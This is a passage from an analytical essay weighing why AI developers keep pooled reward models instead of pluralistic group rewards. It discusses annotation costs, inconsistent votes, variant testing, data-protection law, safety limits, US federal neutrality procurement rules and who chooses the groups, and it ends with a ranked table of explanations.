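These figures are a good reason not to measure every group's opinion on every prompt, but a weaker reason not to train on disagreement, because a reward model learns from all its prompts together. One rater from each group might be enough for training, at ten times the ordinary cost. By the same arithmetic, wages for the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, a dataset Meta released for free, came to between $0.4 million and $1.4 million. A developer can also spend a fixed budget selectively. *Who Should We Listen to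 More?* (Mahbub et al., 2026) studies which personas and comparisons should receive human feedback when the developer has stated whose preferences it most needs to learn well.

Cost also can't explain why developers leave out votes they have already bought, as HelpSteer2's creators did in their first release.

### Votes that aren't preferences

A developer might also doubt that extra votes are worth having, and there is experimental support for this doubt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up preferences from cues in the question, and interpret the same question differently. The paper argues that these problems are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment.

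An analysis of two RLHF datasets found that annotators' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A larger panel averages out random answers but not a shared tendency to pick one option. Suppose that in each of two groups, people with an opinion split evenly between answers A and B, and people without one pick A because it comes first. If 10% of one group and 40% of the other have no opinion, A gets 55% of the votes in the first and 70% in the second. The developer would see a 15-point gap even though opinion is evenly split in both groups, and hiring more raters would only make the developer more confident that the gap reflected a real disagreement.

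This is a serious problem for pluralistic methods, but it is just as serious for the pooled reward, because ordinary pipelines train on majority verdicts like the ones Ghafouri and colleagues overturned. To find inconsistent annotators, a developer needs to know who cast each vote and to ask some people similar questions more than once. Those records would also help it learn group rewards. But it would have to filter carefully, because some people may answer inconsistently when the tool confuses them, as Community Alignment's tool confused many people over 55. Removing them would make the panel less representative.

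### Running several variants

Some pluralistic methods produce a separate model variant for each group or perspective. This may deter developers, though that is mostly an inference. OpenAI says it considered "practical deployment constraints", among other things, when reviewing proposals from its public survey, but doesn't say what they were.

Suppose a developer offers ten variants, each made by adding a small adapter to the same base model:

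| Cost | Effect of ten variants on one base model |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | None |
| Memory for the weights | About 10% more, if each adapter is 1% of the base model's size |
| Fine-tuning | Ten short runs |
| Release tests | Up to ten times as many |
| Monitoring | Ten streams of conversations to check |
| Support and documentation | Ten sets of behaviour to explain |

Testing and monitoring are the main expense of offering several model variants. If a dangerous failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing ten variants to the same standard would take 300,000. After release, a variant that gets 1% of the traffic reaches 30,000 conversations only once the whole product has had 3 million, so faults in variants for the smallest groups take longest to appear.

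If users can combine settings, the developer has even more variants to test. Ten on/off settings make 1,024 combinations, and the adjustable weights in rewarded soups make the number unlimited. The developer can't assume a variant is safe just because the base model passed its tests, since fine-tuning can affect unrelated abilities, as it did in Jo's small model.

The burden of testing may explain why developers avoid training a separate model for each group, but it doesn't explain why they avoid the other methods. Training on soft labels, max-min training and training a model to give several views in one answer each produce a single model to test. Developers also already run products whose behaviour changes with each user's memory and custom instructions, even though nobody can test every possible instruction.

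### Personal data

Training a reward function for a named group may require data about people's politics, religion or ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The suggestion that this restriction has influenced any developer's choice of training method is an inference.

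Data protection law is manageable for annotators' data because a developer can ask them for consent. PRISM's participants gave informed consent, could answer "Prefer not to say" to any demographic question, and appear in the data under pseudonymous identifiers. Two of Community Alignment's five countries, France and Italy, are in the EU, and Meta's researchers still balanced those samples by ethnicity. But people can withdraw consent, and it's hard to remove one person's influence from a reward model already trained on their choices.

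Users pose the harder legal problem, because a product that uses a reward function fitted to Catholics for its Catholic users has to know or guess who is Catholic. It could instead let users pick a perspective without saying whether they share it. Developers can also use methods that need no demographic data, such as VPL, LoRe and pairwise calibration, although a cluster inferred from someone's choices may match their religion closely enough to raise the same legal questions. The law therefore mainly affects which pluralistic method a developer should choose.

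### Fixed limits

One explanation is that some groups will want things a developer refuses to provide. A statement from OpenAI supports this, although it is about written rules. When OpenAI reviewed the survey's proposals, it considered its safety policy and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, especially those that nobody outside the company can override.

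A developer can reply to this by applying its limits first and aggregating preferences afterwards. If S(x) is the set of answers to prompt x that the limits allow, and F is the aggregation rule, it would choose

$$\max_{\pi}\; F\big(R_1(\pi), \ldots, R_K(\pi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(y \mid x) = 0 \;\text{ for every } y \notin S(x)$$

If answer Z breaks a limit in the three-group example, max-min always selects Y, which every group still finds tolerable. The method therefore works with a restricted set of answers.

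But the limit that bans Z hurts only the two smaller groups, since Z was their favourite and was worth nothing to the majority. People also often disagree about the limits themselves, as OpenAI's survey found. If the developer sets those limits before it consults the groups' rewards, pluralism will mostly affect balance and tone.

Training also can't guarantee that a model will never give a particular answer. An adapter fitted to people who dislike refusals could make the model less likely to refuse in general, which is another reason to test every variant.

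### Cheaper substitutes

OpenAI says it is investing in personalisation and custom personalities because no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone. This is an example of a large developer responding to differences between users by letting them adjust the model. OpenAI doesn't give personalisation as a reason for not using group rewards, and it may use them without having said so.

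Remembered preferences are commercially attractive because they need no new reward model, and users who are unhappy with the result can change them themselves. Experiments suggest that this approach captures some, but not all, of the benefit of special training. GPT-5.4 needed only an instruction to match Fu and colleagues' trained models on one of two tests, but on PRISM a personal reward did better than participants' own written instructions. Developers may also be waiting for better evidence, since most experiments on pluralistic training used small models.

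A single default is also easier to debug, though this is an inference. When a user reports a bad answer, an engineer can send the same prompt to the same model. If the product has ten variants, the engineer needs to know which one the user had. If the policy deliberately randomizes its answers, as a proportional lottery does, the engineer may have to send the prompt many times to reproduce the answer, and may then have to argue that it was intended.

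Benchmarks give developers little reason to accept these complications. On RewardBench, for example, a reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair it scores higher. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 99% are equally accurate. The soft-label loss would be 0.67 for the first and 1.85 for the second. A developer that keeps individual votes could report this loss next to accuracy with almost no extra work. Measuring representation is harder, because a general leaderboard has no obvious population to represent.

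Few people who have worked inside these companies have given accounts of them. Rose (2026), who worked on public consultation at Meta and helped to create Community Alignment, recalls in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that many early attempts to bring public input into AI policy were seen as "nice to have", and that organisations easily kept them separate from their core governance. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns consultation in general rather than reward models, but it is consistent with Meta's silence about whether it has trained a deployed model on Community Alignment.

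### Neutrality rules for US government contracts

Since July 2025, developers that sell to the US government have had a political reason to think about how their models handle disagreement. That month, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

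The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. In the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), it told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and to update their own policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies may ask a vendor for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and for the system prompts that govern how a model handles questions open to interpretation. They should generally avoid demanding technical secrets such as model weights. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In guidance issued in May, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the principles.

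The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened its wording. Its draft contract clause of June 2026 required contractors to "ensure" that models followed the principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft named training-data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts as ways to introduce ideological content. The draft also let the government test models against benchmarks it didn't have to reveal in advance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

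GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It replaces the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using them at any time (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). The clause governs GSA's contracts and doesn't repeal the executive order or OMB's memorandum.

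These rules seem to favour some kinds of pluralism over others. An answer that sets out several reasonable views on car-free streets fits the neutrality principle well, and a perspective the user has asked for falls under the exception for prompted judgements. Distributional pluralism is riskier because the model would recommend one position to each user without being asked, which might fail a test for unsolicited ideological content. A product that guessed a user's politics and quietly switched to a matching reward would be hard to defend, since the user would neither have asked for the slant nor be able to see it.

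Neutrality could even require an evaluator panel. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects the idea that a model should never change anyone's political views, because it would have to hide good arguments to achieve this. He proposes **maximum equal approval** instead. A neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. Suppose surveys of two equally large sides gave these results:

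| Answer | One side approves | The other side approves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| E | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| F | 75% | 64% | 69.5% |

A developer that pooled everyone's approval would pick D. One that required strictly equal approval from both sides would pick E, even though both sides prefer F to E. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. That seems the better rule, and a developer following it would pick F. To apply either of Stray's rules, the developer needs to know which side each evaluator is on, and a pooled reward doesn't record that.

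Uncertainty about the government's tests may discourage developers from using pluralistic methods. A developer that doesn't know what will count as ideological content has a reason to prefer short, bland answers and to avoid training runs that someone could describe as fitting a model to conservatives or liberals.

Both effects are inferences, and neither explains much of what developers have done so far. The reports on Llama 3, Nemotron-4 and Tulu 3 all date from 2024, before the executive order. Developers in China, France and Switzerland have published similar training methods, though they presumably care less about American contracts.

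### Who chooses the groups and the weights

A developer that uses group rewards has to choose the groups, how much each counts and which limits apply to all of them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that training can't settle these questions. A model could pursue its objective perfectly and be completely transparent, yet serve one set of people at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing institutions where affected people can contest how developers set objectives and judge results.

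OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its survey because people may find it hard to follow how automated steps turn their answers into rules. It also wants more deliberation and expert input before it makes more consequential changes.

As an alternative, Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. The council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and public petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyse the candidates for risks but wouldn't choose between them. Companies could ignore the result, but only models that followed one of the three constitutions would qualify for the relevant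 federal contracts.

Three approved constitutions would allow something like the multiple defaults that OpenAI has suggested for future work. How much they differed would depend on the council's voting rule. If each constitution needed a simple majority, the same 51 members could choose all three. With a plain lottery for seats, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have a 37% chance of getting no seat. The council would also select from documents written by others, which leaves much power with whoever supplies the pool and prepares the briefing. An American council would be choosing rules for models used worldwide. Frazier presents the plan as a sketch and expects problems in the details.

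Rose prefers that the public set values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. He points to assemblies such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, and to Meta's forums with Stanford, which have grown into a project that several companies share. This division is hard to maintain for reward functions. In the three-group example, the same nine numbers lead to X, Y or a lottery depending on the aggregation rule, so an expert who chooses the rule when implementing the public's preferences can decide which group gets its way.

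Anyone who consults the public also has to decide who counts as the public. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) reports on a Berkeley workshop that compared several answers. Records of real conversations show how users behave, but they leave out non-users and reveal little about why users asked what they did. Researchers can ask more precise questions in paid studies, but a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the workshop participants were unsure how that affects who takes part. The choice of group can reverse the result. In polling shown at the workshop, AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

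These objections to any particular council or survey are good, but they are weak reasons to keep a pooled reward, because pooling also gives groups weights that nobody voted for. Those weights depend on who happened to annotate and how many comparisons each person completed. Group rewards do make the weights explicit, however, and a company may not want to publish the weight it gives each religious group.

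### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by how directly the evidence connects them to developers' decisions. A low-ranked explanation could still be true, because companies have little reason to publish their legal advice or testing budgets.

| Rank | Explanation | Basis | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and memory are a cheaper substitute | OpenAI links personalisation to users' differing needs; experiments give partial support | Why new users get a default that ignores disagreement |
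| 2 | Group preferences conflict with safety limits | Stated by OpenAI, about written rules | Why matters within those limits still get a pooled reward |
| 3 | Nobody has clear authority to choose groups and weights | Partly stated by OpenAI | Why the same gap is acceptable in a pooled reward |
| 4 | Votes may not express real preferences | Experiment by Ghafouri and colleagues | Why developers train on the majority of those votes |
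| 5 | Panels cost too much | Inferred from real pay rates | Why developers discard votes they have paid for |
| 6 | Every variant needs tests and support | Inferred | Why developers avoid methods that produce one model |
| 7 | Benchmarks and debugging favour one answer | Inferred from how benchmarks score models | Why developers don't add a cheap measure of disagreement |
| 8 | Data-protection law restricts group data | Inferred | Why developers avoid methods that need no such data |
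| 9 | US neutrality rules discourage it | Inferred | Choices made before July 2025 or outside the United States |

Even the explanation at the top of the table is based on one company's remark about why it offers personalisation. A published account from a large developer that tried group rewards and gave them up would be better evidence than anything in the table.
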